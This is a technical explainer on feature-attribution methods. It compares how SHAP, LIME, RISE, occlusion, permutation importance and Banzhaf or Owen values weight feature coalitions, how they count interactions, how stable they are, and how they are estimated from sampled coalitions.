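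SHAP and LIME both fit a linear model to masked inputs. SHAP's Shapley kernel gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. With 20 features, a coalition of one feature counts 48,620 times as much as a coalition of ten. The weight in LIME's default kernel increases steadily with coalition size, so the smallest coalitions count least.

### A null feature with a score above zero

In the running example, LIME with its default kernel gives feature 4 a score of 0.03, even though the feature has no effect on the model. The calculation used every coalition, so the score isn't due to sampling noise. Any weighted sum of feature 4's marginal contributions would be 0, so LIME with this kernel doesn't fit the common formula.

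The error comes from dependence between the mask's entries. In the weighted draws, feature 1 is on in 62 per cent of the masks that include feature 4 and in 72 per cent of those that don't. Features 2 and 3 show the same pattern. As a result, v averages 2.40 when feature 4 is on and 2.97 when it is off, a difference of −0.57 that feature 4 does not cause. The regression adjusts for the other features using only linear terms, so it removes all of the false effect if the features don't interact, and most of it if they do.

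Applying the formula to one Harsanyi dividend at a time shows what remains. Each row gives the shares of a dividend of 1:

| Dividend | Score for each member | Score for each feature outside it |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 1 | 0 |
| Two features | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Three features | 0.45 | 0.02 |

Features 3 and 4 each get about 0.01 from the interaction of features 1 and 2, though neither belongs to that pair. Feature 4 also gets 0.02 from the triple. A negative dividend reverses the signs, so a null feature alongside two redundant ones would score slightly below 0.

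Garreau and Mardaoui's formulas for image LIME imply the same error. Garreau and Mardaoui study a shape detector, a model that outputs 1 if every pixel of a given shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel scores exactly 1 and all others score 0, whatever the kernel width. If the shape crosses several superpixels, those outside it generally have nonzero scores. With four superpixels and a shape that crosses two of them, the formulas give the 0.69 and 0.01 in the table.

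In this example, the null feature's score is only 1.5 per cent of the highest one, so few users would notice it on a heat map. It matters more in an audit that treats any nonzero score as proof that a model uses a feature. Taking more samples would make the score more precise but would not bring it to zero.

### How the kernel width changes the scores

The width is meant to control how local the explanation is. The running example shows what it does to the scores when we keep the cosine distance and use no ridge penalty:

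| Width ν | Features 1 and 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.87 | 1.90 | −0.03 |
| 0.25 (default) | 2.14 | 1.46 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 1.34 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1.79 | 1.28 | 0.02 |
| Approaching infinity | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0 |

With a very narrow kernel, the complete input far outweighs the coalitions with one feature missing, and these far outweigh all the rest. The fit then depends on the same d + 1 coalitions as occlusion, so the scores approach the full effects. With a very wide kernel, all coalitions count equally and the scores approach the Banzhaf values. Lin and colleagues describe both limits, but support the narrow-kernel limit with numerical calculations rather than a proof. Between these limits, changing the width can change even the sign of the null feature's score.

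With many superpixels, the default setting is close to the wide limit. Garreau and Mardaoui report that quickshift produced about 60 superpixels per image in their experiments. A random mask then keeps 30 on average, and about 95 per cent of masks keep between 22 and 38. The kernel gives more weight to masks that keep more superpixels, but a mask that keeps 38 has only about 2.5 times the weight of one that keeps 22. Weighting therefore raises the average number kept only from 30 to 30.8.

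The dependence between superpixels also nearly disappears, so k is almost 0 and each member of a pair receives about 0.51 of the pair's dividend, compared with 0.5 under the Banzhaf value. Lin and colleagues compared the weights directly for 10, 15, 20 and 25 features and found almost no difference from the Banzhaf value at any of the default settings they considered. Their kernel for images, equivalent to ν = 0.35, is somewhat wider than Garreau and Mardaoui's.

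The word "local" in LIME's name is therefore misleading for images. The kernel gives inputs near the original a high weight, but the random masks almost never produce such inputs. With 60 superpixels, the chance that a mask keeps 50 or more is about one in 12 million. A typical LIME explanation describes how the model behaves when about half of the image is missing, as RISE does with p = 1/2.

Reducing the width doesn't solve this, because most masks then have such small weights that the ridge penalty shrinks the scores. With 60 superpixels and 1,000 samples, the default penalty shrinks them by about 14 per cent at a width of 0.1 and by more than 99 per cent at 0.05. A user who wants to know what happens close to the original image would do better to draw masks that keep most of it, or to use occlusion.

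### Analyses of image LIME

Garreau and Mardaoui give an exact expression for the scores that LIME without the ridge penalty approaches as the number of samples grows. The number of samples their guarantee requires rises steeply as the number of superpixels increases or the width shrinks. They also show that these limiting scores satisfy linearity, as SHAP values do.

When the kernel is wide and a shape crosses p superpixels, LIME gives each of them a score of about 1/2^(p−1) and gives the rest 0. This is the Banzhaf value of a model that needs all p superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui tested their formula on a handwritten digit with the default 1,000 samples and ridge penalty, and the scores from five runs matched it closely.

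This result makes the choice of segmentation important, because dividing an important object finely can make it look unimportant. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel scores 1. If a different segmentation puts even one pixel of the shape in a neighbouring superpixel, both score about 1/2, although one contains almost the whole shape. If the shape crosses five superpixels, each scores about 1/16, for a total of about 5/16.

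For a linear model, the score of a superpixel is the sum of each pixel's coefficient times the difference between the pixel and its replacement. The width has no effect because the model has no interactions. The formula also confirms the problem with the mean-colour fill, since a uniform superpixel is identical to its replacement and scores 0, however large its coefficients are.

Many networks are smooth enough for a linear approximation to be useful. Garreau and Mardaoui therefore compared LIME with integrated gradients, a method that averages a model's gradient along a straight line between the replacement image and the original. They summed the integrated gradients within each superpixel, took the top five superpixels from each method, and measured overlap as the number shared divided by the number of distinct superpixels across the two lists. On small images, the overlap was 0.99 for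 a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for their deepest network. For InceptionV3, a much larger image classifier, it was 0.35 on photographs, compared with about 0.05 for a random choice. That overlap is too low for one method to replace the other on a large network.

### LIME for tables

For numerical columns, LIME switches a feature off by drawing a value from a different part of its range instead of inserting a baseline. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default procedure. LIME divides each feature's range into four bins, each containing a quarter of the training data. For every sample and every feature, it picks a bin at random and draws a value within it from a truncated normal distribution. The feature counts as on if the drawn value falls in the same bin as the value being explained, and off otherwise. The explanation is therefore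 about a range, such as "age between 40 and 55".

The weights come from the Euclidean distance between the mask and a list of ones, whose square is the number of features that are off. The kernel is therefore

π = exp(−(number of features off)/(2ν²)),

which is a product with one factor per feature. This small change from the image version removes the null-feature error. A feature is on with probability 1/4 before weighting, and after weighting it is on with probability

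q = 1/(1 + 3·exp(−1/(2ν²))),

independently of the others. Both c and k are then 0. Without the ridge penalty, the score is a q-weighted Banzhaf value, so tabular LIME fits the common formula exactly. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that features the model doesn't use get a weight of 0, apart from sampling noise.

However, tabular LIME uses an unusual value function, v(T), which is the average output when the features in T vary within their own bins and the other features take values from the other three bins. Even with every feature on, v(T) is an average over a box around the point, not the prediction at the point. With a wide kernel, q is close to 1/4, so tabular LIME mostly uses coalitions that contain about a quarter of the features. q is 0.35 at a width of 1 and 0.999 at a width of 0.25, where the score is almost a full effect.

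The bins also make scores jump. Take the model F = x₁, with x₁ spread evenly between 0 and 1 and, for simplicity, values drawn evenly within each bin. At x₁ = 0.74, the average is 0.625 inside the bin and 0.458 outside it, so the score is 0.17. At x₁ = 0.76, which is in the top bin, the score is 0.875 − 0.375 = 0.50. A rise of 0.02 in the prediction has tripled the score. Garreau and von Luxburg note that explanations depend only on which bins the input falls into, so they are very stable within a bin and can change completely at its boundary. They found that LIME can produce misleading artefacts for decision trees and other models that divide the input space into regions.

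Changing the kernel width can also reduce a feature's score to 0. Suppose the dividend is 1 for feature 1 alone and −2 for features 1 and 2 together. Feature 1's score is then 1 − 2q, which is positive for a wide kernel, 0 at a width of about 0.67 and negative for a narrower one. The default width has no such effect for a model without interactions.

*Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier analysis by the same researchers, found that LIME can give a score of 0 to a feature that a linear model uses, if the weights depend on the distance between the sampled values and the original ones. The scores for a linear model are proportional to its partial derivatives, so features with a coefficient of zero score 0, but the constant of proportionality differs between features. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, at a width of 1, the first two features scored about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model depends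 equally strongly on both. At a width of 0.53, the second score was 0. The score compares a feature's weighted average inside its bin with the average outside, and at that width the low and high values outside happened to balance, which made the two averages equal. The paper also proves that the fitted model generally doesn't match the original model's output at the point it is meant to explain.

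### Unstable explanations

LIME draws new random masks each time, so two runs on the same input can give different scores. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, cite several studies of this problem and add that the kernel width is hard to tune when there are many features. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes LIME as highly sensitive to segmentation, kernel width and masking method. Fixing the random seed would make every run identical, but LIME would still be just as sensitive to these choices.

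*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes three modified versions of LIME. GLIME builds the kernel into the sampling distribution, as in the derivation above. This avoids running the model mostly on masks with negligible weight, which should help most when the kernel is narrow. BayLIME uses Bayesian regression and reports the coefficients' posterior means. OptiLIME searches for a kernel width for each input that balances stability against the accuracy of the fit, which takes more computation. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) also cites a deterministic version by Zafar and Khan and a set of stability indices by Visani and colleagues.

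Better sampling reduces the variation between runs, but it doesn't determine which width is right. OptiLIME may give two similar inputs different widths, and so different weightings, which makes their scores harder to compare.

Amoukou and Brunel also raise an objection that applies even with exact computation and independent features. Their example is a model that uses x₁ and x₂ when x₆ is negative, and x₃ and x₄ when x₆ is positive. For an input with a negative x₆, changing x₃ can't alter the prediction, yet both LIME and SHAP can give x₃ a nonzero score. They consider this a failure to find the locally important features.

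This differs from the null-feature error because feature 3 isn't null here. When x₆ is off, masking sometimes replaces it with a positive value, and then x₃ matters. Any weighting that includes coalitions without feature 6 can therefore give credit to feature 3, while the full effect keeps x₆ fixed and gives feature 3 a credit of 0. Crediting feature 3 is wrong for someone who wants to know which single changes would alter this prediction, but reasonable for someone who also wants to know what the model would use if x₆ were unknown.

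## Comparing the weightings and what each implies

The table below lists the weights of all six methods and their scores for features 1 to 4 of the running example, F = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1, 1). LIME has two rows because its image and tabular versions weight coalitions differently. t is the number of features in T.

| Method | Output | Masking | Weight of T for one feature | Does the formula hold? | Scores of features 1–4 |
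|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint PDP | prediction | marginal | 1 if T is empty | yes, after subtracting the mean prediction | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Patch-Occlusion | prediction | baseline | 1 if T holds all other features | yes | 3, 3, 2, 0 |
| Joint permutation importance | negative loss | marginal | 1 if T holds all other features | yes, with v as minus the average loss | 6, 6, 4, 0 |
| SHAP | prediction | any of the three | t!(d−t−1)!/d! | yes | 1.83, 1.83, 1.33, 0 |
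| RISE, raw | prediction | baseline (black) | p^t (1−p)^(d−1−t) | only up to a constant | 2.75, 2.75, 2.50, 1.88 |
| RISE, debiased | prediction | baseline (black) | p^t (1−p)^(d−1−t) | yes, for independent on-off units | 1.75, 1.75, 1.25, 0 |
| LIME, images | prediction | mean colour of each superpixel | none with the default kernel | no | 2.14, 2.14, 1.46, 0.03 |
| LIME, tables | prediction | values from other bins | q^t (1−q)^(d−1−t) | yes, without the ridge penalty | 1.31, 1.31, 1.06, 0 |

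The permutation scores, computed for independent standard normal features, are on a different scale because they measure squared loss. The tabular LIME scores use the example's coalition values and q = 1/4, the limit for a very wide kernel. On real data, the bins would also change v.

The features rank in nearly the same order in every row, but the gaps between their scores vary. Feature 1 scores the same as feature 3 under joint PDP, 38 per cent more under SHAP and 50 per cent more under occlusion. Features 1 and 3 have the same effect on their own, so the whole gap comes from how each method counts interactions.

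### How much of an interaction each method counts

The first section rewrote the general formula in terms of Harsanyi dividends:

φ(S) = Σ m(L) · W(L∖S), summed over all L that overlap S.

If we draw a coalition T with probability w(T), W(L∖S) is the probability that T contains every member of L that is not in S. It is also the share of m(L) that goes into the score of S.

By the results in the earlier sections, a single feature in an interaction of n ≥ 2 features gets a share of 0 under joint PDP, 1/n under SHAP, p^(n−1) under the RISE weighting, and 1 under occlusion and permutation importance.

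Image LIME has no such probability, but we can fit its regression to a game with a single interaction worth 1 and read off the coefficients. The LIME row below lists the coefficients for ten superpixels, with the default kernel and no ridge penalty.

| Method | Each member's score, n = 2 | Each member's score, n = 5 | Sum of all scores, n = 2 | Sum of all scores, n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint PDP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
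| SHAP | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| RISE weighting, p = 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.31 |
| LIME, images | 0.58 | 0.10 | 1.16 | 0.51 |
| Occlusion, permutation importance | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

LIME also gives about 0.001 to each superpixel outside the pair and 0.002 to each one outside the group of five. Otherwise, it behaves much like a RISE weighting with p = 0.57, which would give 0.57 to each member of the pair and 0.11 to each member of the group of five. This is because LIME's kernel gives more weight to masks with more superpixels on, so each superpixel is on 57 per cent of the time after weighting.

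SHAP and the RISE weighting at p = 1/2 give the same credit for interactions between two features and differ only for interactions among three or more. In a five-feature interaction, SHAP gives each feature more than three times as much credit as RISE does. A large difference between the SHAP and RISE maps of an image is therefore a sign of interactions among at least three regions, provided that both maps use the same regions and masking and that sampling noise is small.

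For a group S, the share depends only on k, the number of members of L outside S. It is 0 for joint PDP, 1/(k+1) for the Shapley generalised value, p^k for the RISE weighting and 1 for occlusion. Merging features into larger groups reduces k, which brings the methods' scores closer together. In the running example, the range of possible scores narrows from 1–3 for feature 1 to 3–4 for the pair {1, 2}.

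### Which scores add up

The last two columns of the table show which methods satisfy efficiency, meaning that the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline. That difference is the sum of all the dividends, so the scores match it in every game only if each dividend counts exactly once in total. If each of a coalition's n members gets a share c(n) of its dividend, this requires n · c(n) = 1, or c(n) = 1/n. SHAP meets this condition at every size, and no other weighting that depends only on coalition size does.

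Joint PDP does not count interactions between features. Occlusion counts each interaction once for every feature in it, or once for every patch it touches if we score an image patch by patch. So if a classifier recognises an object only when five patches are all visible, that object adds five times its value to the sum of the occlusion map.

Summed over all features, the RISE weighting counts an interaction among n features n · p^(n−1) times. At p = 1/2, it counts pairs once, triples 3/4 of a time and larger groups even less, which is why the running example's Banzhaf values add up to 4.75. At p = 0.9, it counts interactions among 2 to 34 features more than once and larger ones less than once.

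Scores can also add up to the worth of the full coalition by luck, but they don't always. Gevaert and Saeys introduce values with a three-player game in which the players are worth 1, 2 and 4 alone, the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} are worth 3, 5 and 7, and all three players together are worth 8. As a simple candidate for a value, they average the worth of the coalitions that contain each player, which gives 4.25, 5 and 6. They point out that these scores do not add up to 8.

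This candidate is raw RISE with p = 1/2. The overall average of v is 3.75, and removing it as described in the RISE section leaves Banzhaf values of 1, 2.5 and 4.5. These add up to 8 because the only interaction in the game is between players 2 and 3, and the Banzhaf value counts pairs exactly once. A user who finds that the sum matches on one game has learned something about that game's interactions, but hasn't shown that the method is efficient.

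The null-feature property is easier to satisfy, and only raw RISE and image LIME fail it. Subtracting a constant fixes raw RISE, but no single correction fixes image LIME, because the attribution it wrongly gives a null feature depends on which other features interact.

SHAP and the Banzhaf value also both fail to distinguish the AND model from the OR model, because each gives a coalition T the same weight as the coalition of all the other features not in T. With such a weighting, adding features to an empty input gives the same scores as removing them from a complete one. The AND model's output changes only when the last feature is added, and the OR model's changes only when the last is removed, so their features score the same. Changing p makes the scores differ. With n features, each gets p^(n−1) in the AND model and (1−p)^(n−1) in the OR model, so at p = 0.9 two features score 0.9 each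 if both are necessary and 0.1 each if either is enough.

### Semivalues and learned weights

The pure effect, the full effect, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value are all semivalues, because their weights depend only on the size of T. In *ShapBPT*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues trace the family to 1981 work by Dubey, Neyman and Weber and describe it as a way of distributing the total value among the players. By the argument above, the Shapley value is the only semivalue that fits this description.

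There are many semivalues between the four familiar ones. In the running example, SHAP gives each of the four coalition sizes 25 per cent of the weight. Weights of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, in that order or in reverse order, would give two of the semivalues in between.

| Weight on sizes 0, 1, 2, 3 | Features 1 and 2 | Feature 3 | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20, 10 per cent | 1.50 | 1.17 | 4.17 |
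| 25, 25, 25, 25 per cent (SHAP) | 1.83 | 1.33 | 5 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 per cent | 2.17 | 1.50 | 5.83 |

WeightedSHAP, which Kwon and Zou proposed in 2022, learns the weights for coalition sizes from data instead of fixing them in advance. Gevaert and Saeys class it with the methods that explain a single prediction and use conditional masking. Equal weights for all sizes come from the efficiency axiom, which matters little to someone who only wants to rank features. The argument for learning the weights is that some sizes may be more informative about the ranking than others.

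With learned weights, the scores generally no longer add up to the prediction, as the table shows. Scores computed with different learned weights are also hard to compare, since a feature may score higher in one explanation only because its weighting gives large coalitions more weight. Learned weights are best only by the criterion used to learn them, so a user should know what that criterion measures.

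### When SHAP software uses other weights

Some weightings depend on which features are in T as well as how many. An important one is the Owen value, which groups features in a hierarchy. Rashid and colleagues explain that the SHAP package's Partition Explainer applies it to images, where exact Shapley values over pixels are infeasible to compute. The software cuts the image in half along its longer side, then cuts the halves, and so on.

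A pixel's weights depend on the successive cuts that divide the whole image down to that pixel. At each cut, the half without the pixel joins T as a block with probability 1/2. The probability that an interaction counts for the pixel is therefore halved once for each block that contains any of the interaction's other members, however many it contains. If the software runs out of model calls before it reaches single pixels, the pixels in an unsplit region share the region's joint contribution equally.

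We can try this on the running example with two different hierarchies.

| First cut | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} from {3, 4} | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 0 |
| {1, 3} from {2, 4} | 1.75 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 0 |
| SHAP value | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.33 | 0 |

All three rows add up to 5, so efficiency holds, but symmetry fails. Features 1 and 2 play identical roles in the model, yet the second hierarchy gives feature 2 more because it groups features 1 and 3 into one block. Feature 2 gets half of the triple's dividend, while features 1 and 3 get a quarter each.

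Rashid and colleagues simply call these scores Shapley values, which is common and convenient but can mislead. If an object straddles the first cut, its two halves may get different scores for a reason unrelated to the classifier. Their method builds the hierarchy by merging neighbouring regions of similar colour, so the cuts tend to follow the outlines of objects. This should make the blocks more sensible, although the scores still depend on the blocks.

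### The same model under different weightings

Fumagalli and colleagues compared pure, partial and full effects on several trained models, and the weighting made a large difference for some of them. In the film review discussed earlier, the model scores the full sentence 0.8117 on a scale from −1 to 1. With every word masked, the score is still 0.5361, so the model leans towards positive reviews even without the words. The eight words together account for the remaining 0.2756.

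The pure effects of "bad", "but" (whose change of sign came up earlier) and even "acting" are negative, while that of "enjoyable" is positive. SHAP gives "enjoyable" a larger positive score and weakens the negative scores of "bad" and "acting". The full effects are mostly positive. For the same model and sentence, three words, two words or hardly any could count against the film, depending on the weighting.

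Global scores can change sign too. Fumagalli and colleagues trained a neural network on California house prices, with an R² of about 0.75, and used negative risk as the value function. Latitude and longitude each had a negative pure effect, so by this measure, knowing either one alone made the predictions worse than knowing nothing. Their interaction was strongly positive.

This happens, for example, with the model x₁ − x₂, where x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ with mean 0 and variance 1, and the true outcome is always 0. The model is perfect on real data because its two terms cancel. With marginal masking and squared loss, the coalition values are 0 for the empty coalition, −1 for either feature alone and 0 for both. Each feature then has a pure effect of −1, a Shapley value of 0 and a full effect of 1. Revealing a single coordinate of a house can increase the loss in the same way, since the network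 combines it with coordinates from all over the state. Fumagalli and colleagues advise caution with pure effects on risk when the masking breaks the dependence between features.

The weighting doesn't always matter this much. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, the three effects were mostly similar, with the hour of the day as the most important feature. The main difference was that the working-day feature gained importance in the full effects because it interacts with the hour. Commuters presumably rent at different times from weekend riders.

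Correlated features can make the weighting matter even in a model with no interactions of its own. Fumagalli and colleagues used the model 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ at (1, 1, 1, 1), with an unused fourth feature and normally distributed features that all had mean 0 and variance 1. With baseline or marginal masking, every weighting gives 2, 2, 2 and 0. With conditional masking and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, we can work out the exact scores:

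| Weighting | Features 1, 2 and 3 | Feature 4 (unused) | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure effect | 5.60 | 5.40 | 22.2 |
| SHAP | 1.53 | 1.41 | 6 |
| Full effect | 0.07 | 0 | 0.21 |

Knowing any one feature nearly reveals the others, so the first one added gets almost all of the credit and the last gets almost none. The full effect is the only one of the three that gives the unused feature 0, but it also makes the three features the model does use look irrelevant. SHAP gives the unused feature 92 per cent as much credit as a used one. No weighting in the table recovers 2, 2, 2 and 0, so a user who wants to know what the model uses has to change the masking.

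### Sensitivity to small changes

A weighting also affects how much the scores change when the coalition values change slightly, for example because of input noise or a small model update. Lin and colleagues write each method as a matrix that turns the 2^d coalition values into d scores, and they measure the size of that matrix in two ways.

Their first measure bounds how much the scores can change when v changes by a given amount. Both changes are measured as Euclidean lengths, with the change in v taken over all coalitions.

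| Method | Largest amplification | 4 features | 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | √(d+1) | 2.24 | 4.58 |
| SHAP | √(2/d) | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2^(d/2−1) | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| Raw RISE, p = 1/2 | √((d+1)/2^d) | 0.56 | 0.004 |

Like occlusion, the pure effect relies on one shared coalition and one other per feature. If the shared coalition's value is wrong, every score is wrong by the same amount. The Banzhaf value spreads its weight over all the coalitions, so an error in one of them has little effect on the scores.

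Lin and colleagues prove that the Banzhaf value has the smallest amplification of any semivalue, which makes it the most stable, and that occlusion has the largest, which makes it the least stable. Neither satisfies efficiency. Among weightings that do, the Shapley value has the smallest amplification, and the largest amplification stays below 2 for any number of features.

Raw RISE does worse than the Banzhaf value with more than three features, because an error in RISE's constant shifts all the scores together. By the second measure, raw RISE looks twice as stable, for the reason given in the RISE section.

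That second measure suits the case where no coalition value changes by more than ε. A marginal contribution is the difference of two values, so it can change by at most 2ε, and so can any weighted average of marginal contributions. With d features, the vector of scores can therefore change by at most 2√d · ε in Euclidean length. This bound doesn't depend on the weights, so it is the same for SHAP, occlusion and the Banzhaf value.

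The first table is more relevant to independent errors, such as those from estimating each coalition's value with a small random sample of background rows, than to changes in the input or the model, which usually shift many coalition values together. For such changes, the main theorems of Lin and colleagues use the second measure. If the model's output changes by at most C times the distance the input moves, then with baseline or marginal masking the scores change by at most 2√d · C times that distance. The theorems therefore give no reason to prefer the Banzhaf value to SHAP for stability under these changes.

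The type of masking does change the guarantee. With conditional masking, moving the input also changes the distribution of the absent features, which adds a term to the bound. But changing how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs can't change conditional scores. Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative because the bounds depend on the model's worst behaviour on any input. In their experiments, networks trained with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, had more stable Shapley values under every type of masking they tested. Making the model smoother may therefore stabilise the scores more than changing the coalition weights.

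### How the unifying frameworks treat RISE and LIME

Several groups have tried to describe these methods in one scheme, and their schemes differ most over RISE and LIME.

| Framework | Scope | RISE | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert and colleagues | 26 methods, including some that select features instead of scoring them | a summary of its own, the mean when a feature is included | a general family that contains the other weightings |
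| Gevaert and Saeys | attributions and interaction indices | included | included |
| Fumagalli and colleagues | single features, groups and interactions, for one prediction or a dataset | not listed | "not fully covered" |
| Lin and colleagues | methods that are linear in the coalition values | included, with coefficients | included, but without a general formula |

Covert and colleagues separate three choices: how to remove features, which output to explain and how to summarise the results. They recombined these choices to produce more than 60 new methods for their experiments. Partial dependence plots are not among the 26 methods they examine, where the pure effect is instead represented by univariate predictors, which train a separate model on each feature. Covert and colleagues argue that the Shapley value gives the most complete summary because it accounts for interactions and still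 divides up the total, but they accept that the best choice can depend on the use.

Gevaert and Saeys keep the three choices but use a more general formula for the summary, in which each score is a linear combination of coalition values and the coefficients need not pair up into marginal contributions. Raw RISE therefore fits their scheme but not the common formula. LIME's regression step also fits, even with a ridge penalty, because its solution is linear in v. The optional step that first selects a few superpixels does not fit because it is not linear.

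Fumagalli and colleagues use the narrowest formula and derive the most from it. They place joint PDP, Patch-Occlusion, grouped permutation importance and SHAP in one grid of maskings and effects, and distinguish the joint effect of a group from the interaction within it. They leave LIME partly outside the grid because LIME relies on a distance. In their work on SHAP and additive models, Enouen and Liu study what a single weighting can reveal about a model.

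The coefficients that Lin and colleagues list for occlusion, SHAP, the Banzhaf value and RISE at p = 1/2 agree with the weights derived in the previous sections. Their format also gives a quick test of whether a method fits the common formula. For feature i, the coefficient of v(T ∪ {i}) must be the negative of the coefficient of v(T), for every T. In the running example, the Banzhaf value passes, with +1/8 and −1/8 throughout, while raw RISE fails, with +1/8 and 0. LIME with its default image kernel also fails, because for feature 1 the complete input has a coefficient of +0.278 and the input without feature 1 has −0.256. This mismatch is small, but it lets other features' effects into the score.

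This test helps assess *GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026), which expresses attributions as a weighted integral of marginal contributions and counts SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and a linear version of the heat-map method GradCAM as special cases. Fanale says the conditions hold for LIME within its local approximation. That seems right if it refers to the fitted linear model, where adding a feature always changes the output by the feature's coefficient. It can't be true of the original model's marginal contributions under the default image kernel, because a null feature's marginal contributions are all 0 and its LIME score isn't.

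GRALIS combines Shapley weights with gradients along a path, and as a result its scores do not satisfy efficiency. Fanale proves that, if the model is linear in each feature separately, an interaction of n features contributes only 1/n of its value to the sum of the scores. In the running example, the scores would add up to 3 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 3.83, instead of 5.

Gradient methods also depend on the power to which each feature is raised, which coalition weights do not reflect. Fumagalli and colleagues show that gradient times input multiplies each term by the feature's exponent in that term. In the running example every exponent is 1, so the scores equal the full effects, 3, 3, 2 and 0. If we replace x₁x₂ with x₁²x₂, no coalition value changes at (1, 1, 1, 1), and neither does any coalition-based score. But gradient times input now gives feature 1 a score of 2 for that term, and integrated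 gradients splits the term 2/3 to 1/3 between features 1 and 2 instead of equally. Two models with identical coalition values can therefore get different gradient scores, and no choice of w(T) can reproduce the difference.

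## Estimating attributions with a limited number of model calls

So far we have assumed that we know every coalition value in the formulas. Computing each value takes at least one run of the model, and the weighting determines how many values we need.

| Scores wanted | Values of v needed | With 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| Joint PDP, Patch-Occlusion or permutation importance of one group | 2 | 2 |
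| The same for every single feature | d + 1 | 21 |
| SHAP, the Banzhaf value or LIME, without sampling noise | 2^d | 1,048,576 |

Masking can multiply the number of model runs. Computing one coalition's value takes one run with a fixed baseline, but 100 runs with marginal masking over 100 background rows. With that marginal masking, exact SHAP for one prediction with 20 features needs about 105 million runs. For permutation importance, each value requires a full pass over the dataset.

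The time needed to evaluate a coalition also varies. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, timed explanations that used 512 coalitions. They took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds per text on fast decision models, which return probabilities over fixed options in a single pass, and 4 to 41 minutes on a language model that writes out its answer. Some value functions require training a new model for each coalition.

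Fast exact algorithms exist for linear models and trees. For most other models, SHAP, RISE and LIME scores are estimates from a sample of coalitions.

### Sampling random orders

The simplest SHAP estimator follows the definition:

1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Start from v(none), switch the features on one at a time in that order, and evaluate v after each step.
3. Credit each change to the feature just added.
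4. Repeat with new orders and average.

Each order needs d − 1 new values, because v(none) and v(D) are the same for every order. The scores add up to v(D) − v(none), however few orders we draw.

In the running example, feature 1 contributes 1, 2 or 3 depending on the order, with a standard deviation of 0.90. The average over 100 sampled orders has a standard error of 0.09, and halving that error takes four times as many orders.

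Following each order with its reverse gives much less noisy estimates. The average of feature 1's two contributions has a standard deviation of 0.24, compared with 0.63 for two independent orders. A coalition's dividend goes to whichever member is added last. Each member of a pair is last in exactly one of the two orders, so averaging them always gives each member half the pair's dividend, and pair interactions add no noise. All the remaining noise in the example comes from the triple.

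With marginal masking, we can use one background row for a whole order of features and draw another row for the next order, which avoids multiplying the number of model calls by 100. The scores still converge to marginal SHAP when v is a prediction, but not when v is negative risk, because the method then averages the losses instead of taking the loss of the average prediction.

### Sampling coalitions and fitting a regression

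KernelSHAP draws coalitions instead of orders:

1. Evaluate v(none) and v(D).
2. Draw a size t between 1 and d − 1 with probability proportional to 1/(t(d−t)), then a random coalition of that size. Repeat for as many coalitions as the budget allows.
3. Evaluate v at each one.
4. Fit a linear model with intercept v(none) and coefficients that add up to v(D) − v(none), giving every sampled coalition the same weight.

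Equal weights are correct in step 4 because the draws already follow the Shapley kernel. In general, a sampled coalition needs a weight equal to its kernel value divided by the probability of drawing it. Image LIME instead draws coalitions by tossing a fair coin for each feature, then applies the whole kernel as weights in the fit. In both methods, every evaluated coalition helps to estimate every feature's score.

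*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) introduces Leverage SHAP, which improves on drawing coalitions in proportion to the kernel. With 20 features, KernelSHAP draws 30 per cent of its samples from coalitions of 1 or 19 features and under 3 per cent from coalitions of 10. Leverage SHAP draws every size equally often, about 5 per cent each, and corrects for this in the fit. It samples in proportion to leverage scores, which measure how strongly one data point can influence a regression. Musco and Witter prove that a coalition of t out of d features has a leverage score of 1/C(d, t), so each size has the same total.

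A number of evaluations growing roughly as d·log d is provably enough to bring the fit close to the best possible linear fit. The accuracy of the estimated SHAP values depends on how well a linear model can fit v. If v has no interactions, a small sample gives the exact SHAP values. Interactions therefore make SHAP values harder to interpret and increase the number of evaluations needed to estimate them.

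The evidence for the new rule's advantage is mainly experimental, and the theory doesn't fully explain it. *Adalina* (2026) derives bounds for unbiased versions of both methods. The bounds grow at the same rate, with a constant nine times larger for leverage sampling.

### Reusing one set of coalitions

Debiased RISE also uses every mask to score every unit. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, describe a general version, called maximum sample reuse, that works for any semivalue. Suppose we drew coalition T with probability r(T). Its term in the average for feature i is

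v(T) · w(T∖{i}) / r(T) if i is on, and −v(T) · w(T) / r(T) if i is off.

The methods differ only in the weights w, so one stored set of model outputs can be used to compute SHAP values, Banzhaf values and other semivalues without running the model again.

The cost is precision, and it can be severe. Take 20 features and a game in which every coalition has the value 1, so all the true scores are 0. The variance that one evaluated coalition contributes is:

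| How we draw the coalitions | Banzhaf value | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature on with probability 1/2 | 4 | 11,114 |
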